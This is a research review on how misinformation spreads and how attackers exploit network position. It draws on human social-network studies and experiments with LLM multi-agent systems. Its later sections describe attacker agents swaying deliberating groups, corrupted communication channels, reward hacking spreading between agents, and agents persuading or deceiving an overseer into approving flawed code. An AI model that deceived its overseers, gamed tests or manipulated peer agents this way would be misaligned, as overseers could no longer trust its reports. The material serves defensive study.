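An attacker who runs fake accounts can also try to get popular users to follow them and repost their material. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019), in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, simulated this on artificial networks with hubs and clusters like those of real platforms. Each user has a feed that holds a limited number of posts, and either writes a new post or reposts one from the feed. The fake accounts post worthless material that can look as appealing as anything else. The study compared fake accounts that attract followers at random with ones that mostly attract popular users, and measured the average quality of the posts circulating among real accounts.

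Targeting popular users did slightly more damage when each user had less than about a 1% chance of following any given fake account, mainly if people reposted much more than they wrote original posts. Targeting them made little difference at the level of original posting that Lou and colleagues considered more realistic.

Above 1%, targeting popular users did less damage than recruiting followers at random. The popular users' feeds filled up with worthless posts, so adding more could do no further harm there, while many ordinary users followed no fake accounts and kept relatively clean feeds. Recruiting at random spread the same effort across the whole network. Akbarpour and colleagues similarly found that a planner with enough seeds gains little from choosing them well, although here choosing popular users was worse than choosing at random.

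Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) developed the model further in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* and ran it on an empirical network. Infiltrating the community widely was again the most effective tactic they tried, and attackers did less harm when they concentrated on influential users. Hubs still made the network more vulnerable overall, so they can help false material spread even when an attacker gains nothing by targeting them.

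Both studies measure harm as an average over all users, but an attacker who only needs to mislead one important person wouldn't care whether misinformation reached anyone else.

### Trials that chose seeds in real villages

Field trials give the most direct evidence about how to make something spread among people, because researchers randomly assign each village a method for choosing its seeds, the people who receive the information or product first. For ethical reasons, these trials spread useful information and products, so they test seeding in general but not the appeal of falsehoods.

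Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, introduced multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water to 32 Honduran villages with a total of 5,773 people. They worked through a small group in each village, made up of either random villagers, the people whom most others named as contacts, or friends named by randomly chosen villagers. The last method tends to find well-connected people without mapping the social network, since someone with many friends is more likely to be named.

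Villagers redeemed 74.3% of the multivitamin tickets where the seeds were named friends, 66.2% where they were random, and 61.0% where they were the best-connected people. Seeding the best-connected people also worked no better than random seeding for the chlorine. A plausible reason is that the most popular people in a village often know one another, so their reach overlaps, as influence maximization theory describes, while friends of random villagers are more scattered.

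Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, asked villagers who was good at spreading news. In a trial across 521 villages in Haryana, India, they told either these nominees or randomly chosen people about monthly vaccination camps. About 22% more children were vaccinated each month in villages where the nominees were told than in villages where random people were. The nominees were central in the network, but not simply the people with the most friends.

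The latest of these trials also varied how many households it targeted in each village. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments in isolated villages*, mapped the relationships of 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages and gave the targeted households 22 months of health education. Villages needed fewer targeted households to reach a given level of uptake when those households were chosen through named friends. Knowledge spread more readily than behaviour, and effects reached people two steps away from a targeted household.

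Choosing seeds well makes a moderate difference among people. In Kim and colleagues' trial, the best method beat random choice by about 12% in relative terms, while picking the most connected people did no better than random choice.

### Whose removal would reduce the spread?

DeVerna and colleagues estimated the effect of banning superspreaders by deleting their accounts from a record of past retweets. Deleting the top ten accounts removes over 34% of the retweets, and deleting the top 1,000 removes between 73% and 78%. This method assumes that people who retweeted a banned account would not have retweeted something else instead.

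Supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower in 2020, but they were the only source for just 11.3% of their followers. The other followers would still have encountered some fake news without any supersharers.

In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They fitted an extended version of Truong and colleagues' simulation model to 819,952 Italian posts and reposts about COVID-19 vaccines from 2020 and 2021. In each of 30 simulated networks of 50,000 accounts, they banned five accounts on day 186 and let the simulation continue. They compared the outcome with that of a run without a ban, from which they deleted the same five accounts afterwards.

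| How the study chose the five accounts | Fall in the share of low-quality content, deleting accounts afterwards | Fall with a live ban |
|---|---|---|
| An h-index that gives more weight to recent activity | 7.5 points | 5.9 points |
| A machine-learning model of user behaviour | 7.4 points | 6.6 points |
| Number of low-credibility reposts | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Similarity to other accounts in what they repost | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |

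For the two methods that worked, the benefit of a live ban was about 21% and 12% smaller than predicted, because the remaining users reposted other low-quality material. The gap was larger when measured by the number of connections that carried such material. With the h-index, deleting accounts afterwards removed 36% of these connections, while a live ban removed 11%.

Removing the accounts that reposted most barely reduced the low-quality content, even when those accounts were chosen in hindsight. This is the clearest evidence that the most active sharers aren't necessarily the ones worth removing. Frequent reposters mostly pass on material that is already circulating, which other people can also share.

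The ranking also became outdated. In the real Italian data, the five leading accounts accounted for about 65% of low-quality reposts a day after the researchers finalized the list, but only about 40% by day 120.

Real bans could work better or worse than simulated ones. Banned users cannot return in the simulator, for example, but Ahmed reported that one of the twelve anti-vaccine figures had opened a new Instagram account and gained nearly 65,000 followers. Simulated users also follow fixed rules, so the simulator cannot show whether a ban would make real people more cautious or more defiant.

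A platform can also limit how much everyone posts, without deciding whom to remove. Grinberg and colleagues calculated that a cap of 20 political links per account per day would have cut content from fake-news sources by 32%, while affecting 1% of what people other than supersharers posted. This too is a calculation on past data, so it doesn't account for how people might respond to the cap.

### What could carry over to AI agents

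In any network that carries messages, sharing misinformation, causing it and being worth removing are different things. In the star-shaped refund system, the supervisor may send the most messages, but a false purchase date comes from the database agent. Isolating the database agent would not be enough if the customer-facing agent could read the same poisoned record. A defender who tests a quarantine by deleting one agent's messages from old logs would miss this, just as hindsight studies of bans miss the reposting that replaces what the banned accounts shared. Defenders have an advantage over researchers who use Twitter data, because a system can log every hand-off, not only the original author.

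The extreme concentration of sharing probably doesn't carry over to multi-agent systems. It depends on human habits, such as retweeting all day out of an intense interest in politics. The average supersharer in 2020 was 58 years old, and supersharers were more often women and Republicans than the rest of the panel. In a multi-agent system, the developer largely determines how often each agent writes and to whom. One agent might send nearly all the messages, or all might send equally many, and figures such as 0.1% or 0.3% from human studies don't help predict which.

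Lou and colleagues' result about full feeds might apply where many agents share a platform, because an agent can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. It is much less relevant to the refund system, where the attacker needs one wrong decision rather than a low average quality of messages.

In Watts and Dodds' model, well-connected people are hard to convince because each contact is a small fraction of everyone they listen to. The result depends on this weighting, which researchers can measure in AI agents. An agent at a hub that weighs its sources the same way will resist a single false message better than an agent with two contacts. But if it believes whatever any one contact writes, having more contacts gives an attacker more ways to reach it and the false message more places to go next.

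## Do better-connected agents sway other AI agents more?

A well-connected agent can spread a falsehood or resist it, depending on how agents weigh what they hear. Researchers have measured this in language models, using small groups that discuss a question and large populations that settle on a shared word. An attacker usually did more damage from a better-connected position. But models differ greatly in how readily they conform to their neighbours, and this sometimes mattered more than position. No agent in these studies gave orders or held records that the others lacked.

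### How agents change their minds

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini and colleagues borrowed a model that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how opinions change in human groups. Agents discuss a question in rounds. In each round, an agent's new belief is a weighted average of its first belief (the one it held before the discussion), its current belief and the beliefs of its neighbours:

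bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

Here bᵢ(t) is the belief of agent i in round t, such as the probability it gives to the answer "refuse the refund", and sᵢ is its first belief. γ (gamma) is the weight the agent gives to that first belief. A share α (alpha) of the remaining weight goes to its current belief, and the rest goes to its neighbours' beliefs. wᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's attention that goes to neighbour j, and these shares add up to 1.

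Suppose an agent starts out 90% sure that the shop should refuse the late jacket. It is now 60% sure, and its neighbours are all certain that the shop should pay, so they are 0% sure it should refuse. If the agent gives equal weight to its first belief, its current belief and its neighbours' belief (γ = 1/3 and α = 1/2), its next belief is the average of 90%, 60% and 0%, which is 50%. If the neighbours' beliefs stay the same, the agent's belief settles at 45%.

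The 45% is halfway between the agent's first belief and its neighbours' belief. Once an agent has settled, its current belief no longer pulls it anywhere, so only the other two terms matter. The neighbours' weight in this final balance is ψ (psi):

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

ψ measures how readily an agent yields to its neighbours. At 0, the agent ignores them, and at 1, it ends up giving no weight to its own first belief. In the example, ψ is 0.5.

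### What one unyielding agent can do from each position

Now suppose one agent is an attacker that never changes its belief. If the honest agents have no attachment to their first beliefs (γ = 0), everyone connected to the attacker, directly or through others, ends up sharing its belief, whatever its position in the network. This happens because each round moves the honest agents a little closer to the attacker's belief, and they have no tendency to return to their first beliefs.

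Position then affects only how fast the other agents move towards the attacker's belief. Suppose there are six agents, and each honest one puts half its weight on its current belief and splits the other half equally among its neighbours. If the attacker is the hub of a star, the gap between its belief and everyone else's halves every round. In a fully connected network (a mesh), halving the gap takes about seven rounds. If the attacker is a leaf of the star, it takes about 13, because the attacker can influence the other four leaves only through the hub, which also listens to them.

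Speed still matters if the discussion has a deadline. After ten rounds, the honest agents would have moved almost all the way to the attacker's belief if the attacker controlled the hub, about 65% of the way in the fully connected network, and about 40% of the way if it controlled a leaf.

If the honest agents keep some attachment to their first beliefs, position changes the final outcome too. Abedini and colleagues measured the attacker's share of the outcome, meaning the weight of its belief in the average final belief of all N agents. If every honest agent has the same ψ and gives the attacker a share w of its attention wherever the two are linked, the formulas are:

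- Hub of a star: 1/N + (N − 1)ψ/N
- Fully connected network: 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / [N(1 − ψ(1 − w))]
- Leaf of a star: 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / [N(1 − ψ²(1 − w))]

The 1/N in each formula is the attacker's own belief, which counts towards the average. The hub formula has no w because the leaves hear only from the hub. A leaf can sway the other leaves only through the hub, which passes on a diluted version of the leaf's belief.

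With six agents, a ψ of 0.5 and equal attention to every neighbour (w = 0.2), the attacker's share is about 0.58 at the hub, 0.31 in the fully connected network and 0.23 at a leaf. Abedini and colleagues proved that the order is always the same when ψ and w lie strictly between 0 and 1. The size of the gap depends on how readily the honest agents yield:

| Weight on neighbours (ψ) | Attacker at the hub | Attacker in a fully connected network | Attacker at a leaf |
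|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker's position matters little when the other agents are extremely stubborn or extremely yielding. Very stubborn agents barely change their beliefs for anyone, and agents with no attachment to their first beliefs eventually give in to an attacker anywhere in the network. A leaf among very yielding agents has a share of 0.56, more than twice the 0.25 of a hub among very stubborn ones.

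Adding honest agents dilutes an attacker's share, but much less if the attacker is the hub. If agents pay equal attention to all their neighbours, the share of an attacker at a leaf, or anywhere in a fully connected network, shrinks towards zero as the group grows, while the share of an attacker at the hub falls only as far as ψ.

### What happened when language models deliberated

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Ministral 3 14B. Groups of six agents answered 200 multiple-choice questions, half of them about common sense and half about which software tool suits a request. Each agent first answered alone, and the group then exchanged messages for ten rounds. The researchers told one agent to defend a wrong answer throughout.

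In every round, each agent stated a probability for every possible answer. The researchers then found the weights that best reproduced these statements; the agents did not use the equation themselves. The fitted equation accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the question set. When the researchers fitted the weights on the rounds up to the seventh and forecast the last three, it accounted for 77% to 97%. That forecast is a fairly easy test, because opinions had usually settled before the tenth round.

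In this experiment, the average attack success rate was 0.65 at the hub, 0.33 in the fully connected network, and 0.24 at a leaf. Some models were much easier to mislead than others, but the three rates fell in the same order for every model.

These success rates measure something different from the formulas' shares of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23, although the numbers look very similar. A share is a weight in an average of beliefs that includes the attacker's own. The success rate is the fraction of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, counted only on questions that all of them answered correctly when there was no attacker. An agent can shift a long way towards the attacker without changing its answer, or change its answer after a small shift if it was undecided. The formulas also assume a value for ψ that was not measured in these groups. The experiment therefore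 supports the order the formulas predict, but not the exact numbers.

A star is also an extreme case, because a compromised hub both spreads its own view to every leaf and stops the honest leaves from hearing one another. The experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributes to the hub's advantage. In most large networks, messages can also bypass a hub.

### Overturning a convention

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro and colleagues tested hubs in networks of this kind by simulating 10,000 agents playing the naming game. In this game, two linked agents each say one of two words, such as "husband" or "wife", and gain points if the words match or lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five interactions. Over many rounds, the agents usually settle on one word without being told which.

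Querying a language model for every move would cost too much at this scale, so the researchers used response policies that an earlier study had taken from four older models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. A policy lists how likely the model is to say each word for every possible memory of recent interactions.

To attack an established convention, they replaced some agents with a committed minority that always says the other word. They then looked for the critical fraction, the smallest minority that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The agents had 8.6 links on average in the most uneven network and 4.8 in a nearly even one. The medians cover all four models and 11 pairs of words:

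| Where the committed agents sit | Most uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| At the best-connected positions | 3% | 6% |
| At random positions | 16% | 13% |
| At the least connected positions | 35% | 15% |

In the uneven network, an attacker would need about 260 of the 10,000 agents if it could choose the hubs, but about 1,600 if it had to take agents at random. Choosing the hubs helps less in the nearly even network, where most agents have four or five links and the hubs are small.

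These differences almost disappear when we count speaking turns instead of agents. In the main version of the game, the simulation picks a link at random and the agents at both ends speak, so an agent with 50 links speaks ten times as often as one with five. The best-connected 2.5% of agents in the uneven network had about 55 links each, so they took about 16% of all speaking turns. A random 16% of agents also takes 16% of the turns, and the 35% with the fewest links take between 16% and 18%. The calculation is rough because it uses medians over many different conditions, but it suggests that hubs are efficient targets in this game mainly because they speak more often.

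A control experiment on unattacked populations is consistent with this. Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every interaction but kept each agent's number of links the same. Hubs still reached a high level of agreement slightly earlier than other agents, by almost the same margin as in a fixed network. They concluded that the hubs' lead at that stage came from interacting more often, not from having lasting neighbours.

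### How much the model and the convention matter

Hubs were never worse targets than random agents in any condition that Passaro and colleagues tested, but the size of the critical fraction varied widely with the model. It also depended on whether the established word was the one that the population tends to choose when everyone can talk to everyone. In the most uneven network, with committed agents at random positions, the median critical fractions were:

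| Model behind the agents | To overturn the preferred word | To overturn the other word |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 0.1% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 9% |

Llama was the main exception. In six of its nine word pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the less preferred word, too few for the method to detect any effect of placement. In 15 conditions, all with Llama, the established convention collapsed without any attacker. Across the whole study, there were also 27 conditions in which the convention changed only when at least 95% of agents were committed. Seven of these, all with the committed agents at the least connected positions, required every agent to be committed.

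Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found even larger differences between pairs of conventions in a single population. In their naming games any agent could talk to any other, so position played no part. With agents built on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, while reversing the change took more than 63%. Experiments with people have put the critical fraction at about 25%, but these results show that for AI agents it can depend on both the existing convention and the proposed alternative.

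The population's current convention can also be easier to replace in stages. Flint and colleagues found that moving the agents to an intermediate word first sometimes required fewer committed agents than a direct change, or made an otherwise impossible change possible. However, fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word reduced the total number of committed agents needed. The useful routes tended to pass through the same few words, so an attacker's chances depend on which alternative words exist as well as on which agents it controls.

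The naming game is also much simpler than most work that agents do. Both words are equally good, so there is no right answer to check, and agents cannot argue or explain. In the refund example, the jacket has a real purchase date, and an agent that can look it up has a reason to ignore its neighbours. The critical fraction of 3% applies to one kind of agreement in one kind of network, so we can infer little from it about how many agents an attacker would need to compromise in a working system.

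### What happens next to a cheating neighbour

Agents can also copy behaviour without being asked to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could submit honest code anyway or report the faulty test. Writing code just to satisfy the test counted as cheating, and their instructions forbade it.

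In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. Whether cheating spread depended heavily on the task. On one problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On another problem, none of the 3,055 submissions were cheats.

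Every agent in these networks had the same number of neighbours, so the experiment cannot show whether a hub would have spread the cheating further. It does help with a question that influence maximization theory leaves open, which is whether an agent needs to see something from several sources before adopting it. In a separate experiment, Vaid varied how many teammates' cheats an agent could see in a shared record that marked them as accepted:

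| Model | Cheated after seeing none | After seeing one | After seeing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect, and the next two together added 4 to 10 percentage points. Unlike a complex contagion, this shows diminishing returns. If other falsehoods spread in the same way, an attacker would gain by scattering compromised agents so that their audiences do not overlap. In the large networks, cheating reached slightly more agents where links were random (34%) than where neighbours were also linked to one another (26%), although the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

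The result may not carry over to false claims, because a working cheat lets an agent pass a test it could not otherwise pass, while a false purchase date offers no such benefit. The label also mattered, since the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68% after an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

When the cheater endorsed its approach in a team chat, 53 of 84 agents copied it, about as many as when it said nothing (54 of 84). A warning from an honest agent cut this to 18 of 84. In the large networks, such warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. An attacker's influence therefore depends on what other messages its neighbours receive, which is another reason why the hub of a star network is valuable to an attacker.

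Models also differed in how often they copied the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. That may not hold for every Claude model or every task. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### How unequal are real agent networks?

The advantage of hubs in the naming game depended on some agents having far more links than others. Researchers can observe how unequal links become outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents post, comment on one another's posts and vote.

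Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, mapped the comments of 39,924 accounts. Half of the accounts had received comments from six others or fewer, while the most popular had received comments from 1,031. A densely linked core contained 343 accounts, or 0.9% of the total. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions. Well-connected agents mostly interacted with poorly connected ones, so the network somewhat resembled a collection of star-shaped clusters.

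The accounts that receive the most comments differ from those that comment most widely. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied the site's first 12 days. One account commented on the posts of 3,473 others, while the most popular author received comments from 423. No account was among both the top 20 commenters and the top 20 authors, as ranked by a standard measure of these two roles. Only about 1% of the links between accounts ran in both directions.

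This makes it hard to say which agent is best connected. Other agents respond to a popular author's posts, while a prolific commenter puts its text under thousands of posts, where the authors and later readers may see it. The better seed depends on what agents read before they write, which the comment records do not show.

Sodano and colleagues tested how well the network stays connected when accounts are removed. After they removed a random 20% of accounts, the largest connected group made up 78% of the network. That figure was 49% when they removed the 20% that had received comments from the most accounts, and 15% when they removed the 20% that had commented on the most accounts. Accounts that comment on many others therefore do the most to keep the network connected. The test measures only which accounts can still be reached through a chain of comments, in either direction, so it does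 not show whether these commenters change other agents' minds.

A few agents also act as bridges between others. In *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 11,874 agents over 30 days, the top 1% of agents held only 10% to 12% of the links but about 46% of the total betweenness, a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest paths between other agents. Ranking agents by their number of links would miss much of this concentration. But an agent on many shortest paths may be better placed to stop a message than to start one.

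*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes visible exposure, which is the set of messages the network lets an agent see, from realized influence, which is how much each source actually changes the agent's beliefs. The Moltbook studies measure activity and attention, so they describe exposure but not influence. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) questions whether the early site was meaningfully social, and describes a mixture of agents reacting in parallel and posts that drew little response. Price and colleagues found that half of the accounts were active for less than three minutes, and an agent that stops posting cannot pass on anything it reads later.

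The Moltbook data have other weaknesses. Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post, so their map omits some links to the most popular authors. Nobody had verified that every account belonged to an AI agent. Hou and Ji note that people write the agents' instructions, so some of the inequality may reflect their owners' choices. The data show that a platform for agents can quickly develop very large hubs, but they don't show that the critical fractions from the naming game apply there.

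### When readiness to yield outweighs position

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a more persuasive attacker receives a larger share w of its neighbours' attention, which can make up for a poor position up to a point. In the six-agent example with a ψ of 0.5, a leaf that captures about half of the hub's attention has the same share of the outcome as an ordinary attacker in a fully connected network. But even if the hub listens to no other agent, the leaf's share reaches only 0.42, compared with 0.58 for an attacker at the hub, because the hub remains attached to its own first belief.

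The neighbours' readiness to yield has no such ceiling, and it varies widely in practice. In one set of trials by Abedini and colleagues, with the same instructions for every model and no defence in place, the attack success rate averaged across positions was 49% for Ministral 3 14B and 9% for GPT-OSS-120B. This more than fivefold difference exceeds the effect of moving the attacker from a leaf to the hub, which raised the average rate less than threefold. Telling the honest agents to be more stubborn and more persuasive generally made attacks less successful, though only slightly for Ministral. However, agents that ignore false messages may also ignore corrections.

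Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, measured persuasion between pairs of agents, which removes the effect of position. In three settings, one agent asked an overseer to approve something the overseer had reason to reject, such as code with a security flaw. Telling the first agent to persuade the overseer raised the approval rate by 19 percentage points on average. Some of that increase came from extra attempts, because a persuading agent could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. No model was consistently the most persuasive, and the effect varied by setting and by pair of models.

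Smith and colleagues also tested two research agents that worked as peers and shared a forum. One agent tried to persuade the other to pursue an unproductive line of research, which raised the rate of such switches by 21 percentage points. A single agent can therefore redirect a peer without authority over it or a large audience.

In a real network, the effect of an agent's position may also be hard to separate from other agents' readiness to yield. Agents with similar instructions may talk mostly to one another, so an agent's neighbours may agree with it before it has said anything. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulates this overlap by making an agent's starting opinion depend on its place in the network. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) varies how strongly agents link to others of their own kind, and concludes that neither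 the network nor the model alone explains the outcome.

If every agent runs on the same model with similar instructions, an agent's number of links is a reasonable first guide to how many others it could sway. It is a weaker guide in a system that mixes models, because an agent with a few easily swayed neighbours could do more harm than one with many stubborn neighbours. The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts this, but the naming-game studies and Vaid's networks did not test it because they used the same model for every agent within a population.

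What an agent says can matter as much as how many others hear it. In Smith and colleagues' oversight settings, telling the first agent to deceive the overseer raised approvals by 31 percentage points, while telling it to persuade the overseer raised them by 19. Deception worked by giving the overseer false facts. The database agent in the refund example could do its damage the same way, even though it had only one link.

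## When agents have fixed roles, which can do the most damage, and can an attacker reach them?

The agents in the discussion and naming-game studies were interchangeable, but most working systems give each agent its own job, as the refund system does. In a small system like this, the damage an agent can do depends less on how many links it has than on whether it supplies facts that no other agent can check, and how heavily the final decision relies on those facts. The most damaging places to attack tend to be the hardest for an outsider to reach.

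### Facts that nobody else can check

Suppose the refund system uses its star layout, the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and the customer bought the jacket 40 days ago. If the database agent reports 20 days, the supervisor will probably approve the refund, because no other agent has seen the purchase record.

If the customer had also uploaded a dated receipt, the customer-facing agent would report 40 days, and the supervisor would have a reason to look again. If the shop had sold the jacket as non-refundable, the supervisor would refuse the refund whatever the date. The database agent has one link in all three cases, but its false report is likely to succeed only in the original one.

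### Corrupting one channel at a time

Li and colleagues measured this kind of difference in *MESA*. They intercepted the messages on one channel and had a language model replace them with relevant but false information. They changed nothing else, so the agents that received the false messages could believe, ignore or correct them, or pass them on.

They repeated this for every channel in eight layouts. Six are common designs: chain, ring, star, hierarchy, mesh, and a six-agent hybrid with 14 channels. The other two are random networks of seven agents. In each run, all the agents used the same model, one of five open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters.

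They also tested two kinds of task in which the agents share more information than in customer service, where each agent has its own records or authority. In software engineering, the agents have different roles, such as architect, coder and tester, but all receive the same specification for each of 50 programming problems. In the debates, identical agents discuss 75 maths and commonsense questions, which all of them can see.

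In customer service, the average attack success rate ranged from about 35% in the chain to about 10% in the mesh. In the debates, it reached only about 7% in the most vulnerable layout. Debating agents can see the question and work out the answer again, but a customer-service supervisor cannot work out the purchase date without access to the purchase records. Shared information may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, a customer-service case ends in a yes or no, which one false fact can flip.

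Attack success also varied by channel within each layout. In customer service, the most damaging 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. This figure somewhat overstates the concentration, because Li and colleagues picked the worst channels after seeing the results, and some channels will have looked bad by chance. Predicting the damaging channels in advance is a harder test. The weakest model also solved only eight of the 20 cases in the hierarchy before any attack, which left little data.

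### Predicting the damaging channels

Li and colleagues' ranking uses eight measures, none of which requires data from attacks. Six come from the communication graph:

- the share of shortest paths that run through the channel
- how long the detour would be without it
- whether there is any detour at all
- three counts of the links at its two ends.

A channel scores lower when the agents at its ends have more links, on the reasoning that well-connected agents have more chances to compare the messages they receive. All else being equal, a hub therefore counts as safer than a leaf under this score.

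The other two measures come from test runs on ordinary tasks. In one, the researchers removed the channel and recorded how much the system's accuracy fell. In the other, they kept the channel but replaced its messages with filler that contained no information. They then ranked the channels on each measure and averaged the ranks:

score(e) = (1/8) Σ r_f(e)

Here r_f(e) is the rank of channel e on measure f, scaled from 0 (least risky) to 1 (most risky). To keep the test fair, they did the test runs on half of the tasks and compared the ranking with attacks on the other half.

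The table shows the share of successful customer-service attacks that began on the chosen channels, for five layouts without the mesh or the random networks:

| How the channels were chosen | Top 10% of channels | Top 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Graph measures alone | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| Graph measures and test runs | 33.9% | 42.9% |

Choosing channels at random covers more than 10% of the attacks because these systems are so small. The chain has four channels, so a tenth of them rounds up to one, which is a quarter of the total. In four of the five layouts, the smaller budget allows only one channel.

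The graph measures alone were barely better than chance, partly because they cannot distinguish between the channels of a ring, which all occupy equivalent positions. Adding the test runs doubled coverage at the smaller budget to 33.9%, close to the 39.6% that Li and colleagues could reach by ranking the channels on the attack results themselves. At the larger budget, adding the filler test to the graph measures raised coverage by 19.4 percentage points, while adding the channel-removal test raised it by 14.3.

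These test runs show how much a decision relies on a channel, but not whether another agent could have supplied the same information. Li and colleagues tried to measure that directly by checking how closely each message resembled anything else the receiver had, but they dropped the measure because it mostly reflected how many other messages the receiver had. The evidence that unique information matters therefore comes mainly from the contrast between customer service and the other tasks.

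In software engineering, the ranking beat random choice by only 1.2 percentage points at either budget. Li and colleagues attribute this to the shared specification, which lets agents check one another's work. But a ranking based on the attack results did much better than chance there, so some channels did matter more than others, and the test runs did not identify them. In the two random networks, which offer many alternative routes, the ranking had almost no relation to the damage. When the researchers rebuilt the customer-service system in LangGraph, a framework developers use for real products, the scores again correlated strongly with attack success in every layout except the mesh, where almost no attack succeeded.

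Corrupting one channel is also a weaker attack than compromising an agent. Suppose an attacker alters the database agent's message to the supervisor in a mesh. The other three agents still receive the true date from the database agent, and any of them can pass it on. If the attacker controls the database agent, all four of its messages contain the false date, and the other agents have no second source for the true one. The 10% success rate in the mesh may therefore greatly understate what a compromised database agent could do there.

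### Are hierarchies safer?

An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, first posted in 2024), made whole agents faulty. Its results are often cited in favour of hierarchies. It tested six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now well behind newer models, on programming, trick arithmetic, translation, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better.

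They introduced errors in two ways. One was to rewrite an agent's profile so that it did its usual job but made mistakes that were hard to notice. The other was to insert errors directly into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. Only one agent was faulty at a time:

| Structure | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final answer | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
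| Hierarchy | Debater or solver | Judge or critic | 5.5 |
| Flat group | Assistant or programmer | User agent or AI assistant | 10.5 |
| Chain | Programmer | Tester | 23.7 |

These falls are points on a scale from 0 to 100, although the paper's summary gives them as percentages. The systems scored about 60 without a faulty agent, so the relative losses were larger, at roughly 9% in the hierarchies, 17% in the flat groups and 39% in the chains.

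In the hierarchies, the faulty agent was always a subordinate. One of these systems has two debaters and a judge, so when one debater is faulty, an honest judge still hears the other. In the chains, the faulty programmer was the agent that wrote the code. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the layout with that of a second opinion. It shows that a system with an honest leader can survive a faulty subordinate, but it doesn't cover hierarchies whose leader is compromised.

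Huang and colleagues ran a few smaller tests, which suggest that faulty leaders do more damage than faulty subordinates. In Camel, one of the flat systems, a "user" agent gives instructions to an assistant. Camel solved 62.2% of the programming problems with no faulty agent, 29.3% with a faulty assistant and 25.3% with a faulty user agent. MetaGPT, one of the chains, solved 50.0% with no faulty agent, 26.8% with a faulty programmer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. The gaps between the roles are only seven or eight problems out of 164, so they are weak evidence.

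A test with two faulty agents gave a larger difference. In AgentVerse, one of the hierarchies, the solver works on the answer and a planner sets the solver's direction. When the researchers rewrote the solver's profile to make it faulty, the system answered 16% of 50 arithmetic questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 14% when they also made the critic faulty, and to 2% when they made the planner faulty instead of the critic. When they inserted errors into messages rather than rewriting profiles, accuracy was 14% with the solver and critic faulty and 12% with the solver and planner faulty, a difference of one question.

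In *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for systems in which a planner directs an executor, performance fell especially sharply when the planner ran on a weak model. This support is indirect because the planner was weak rather than hostile, but the result suggests that the rest of the system has trouble making up for bad plans.

### What extra checking recovered

Huang and colleagues also compared errors that are easy to detect with errors that are hard to detect. Self-collaboration, the other chain, runs its code through a compiler, a program that rejects code with faulty syntax. The system solved 76.2% of the programming problems normally and 75.6% when the researchers inserted syntax errors. When they inserted code that ran but did the wrong thing, the rate fell to 40.9%. The faulty agent held the same position in both tests, but the compiler could detect only the syntax errors.

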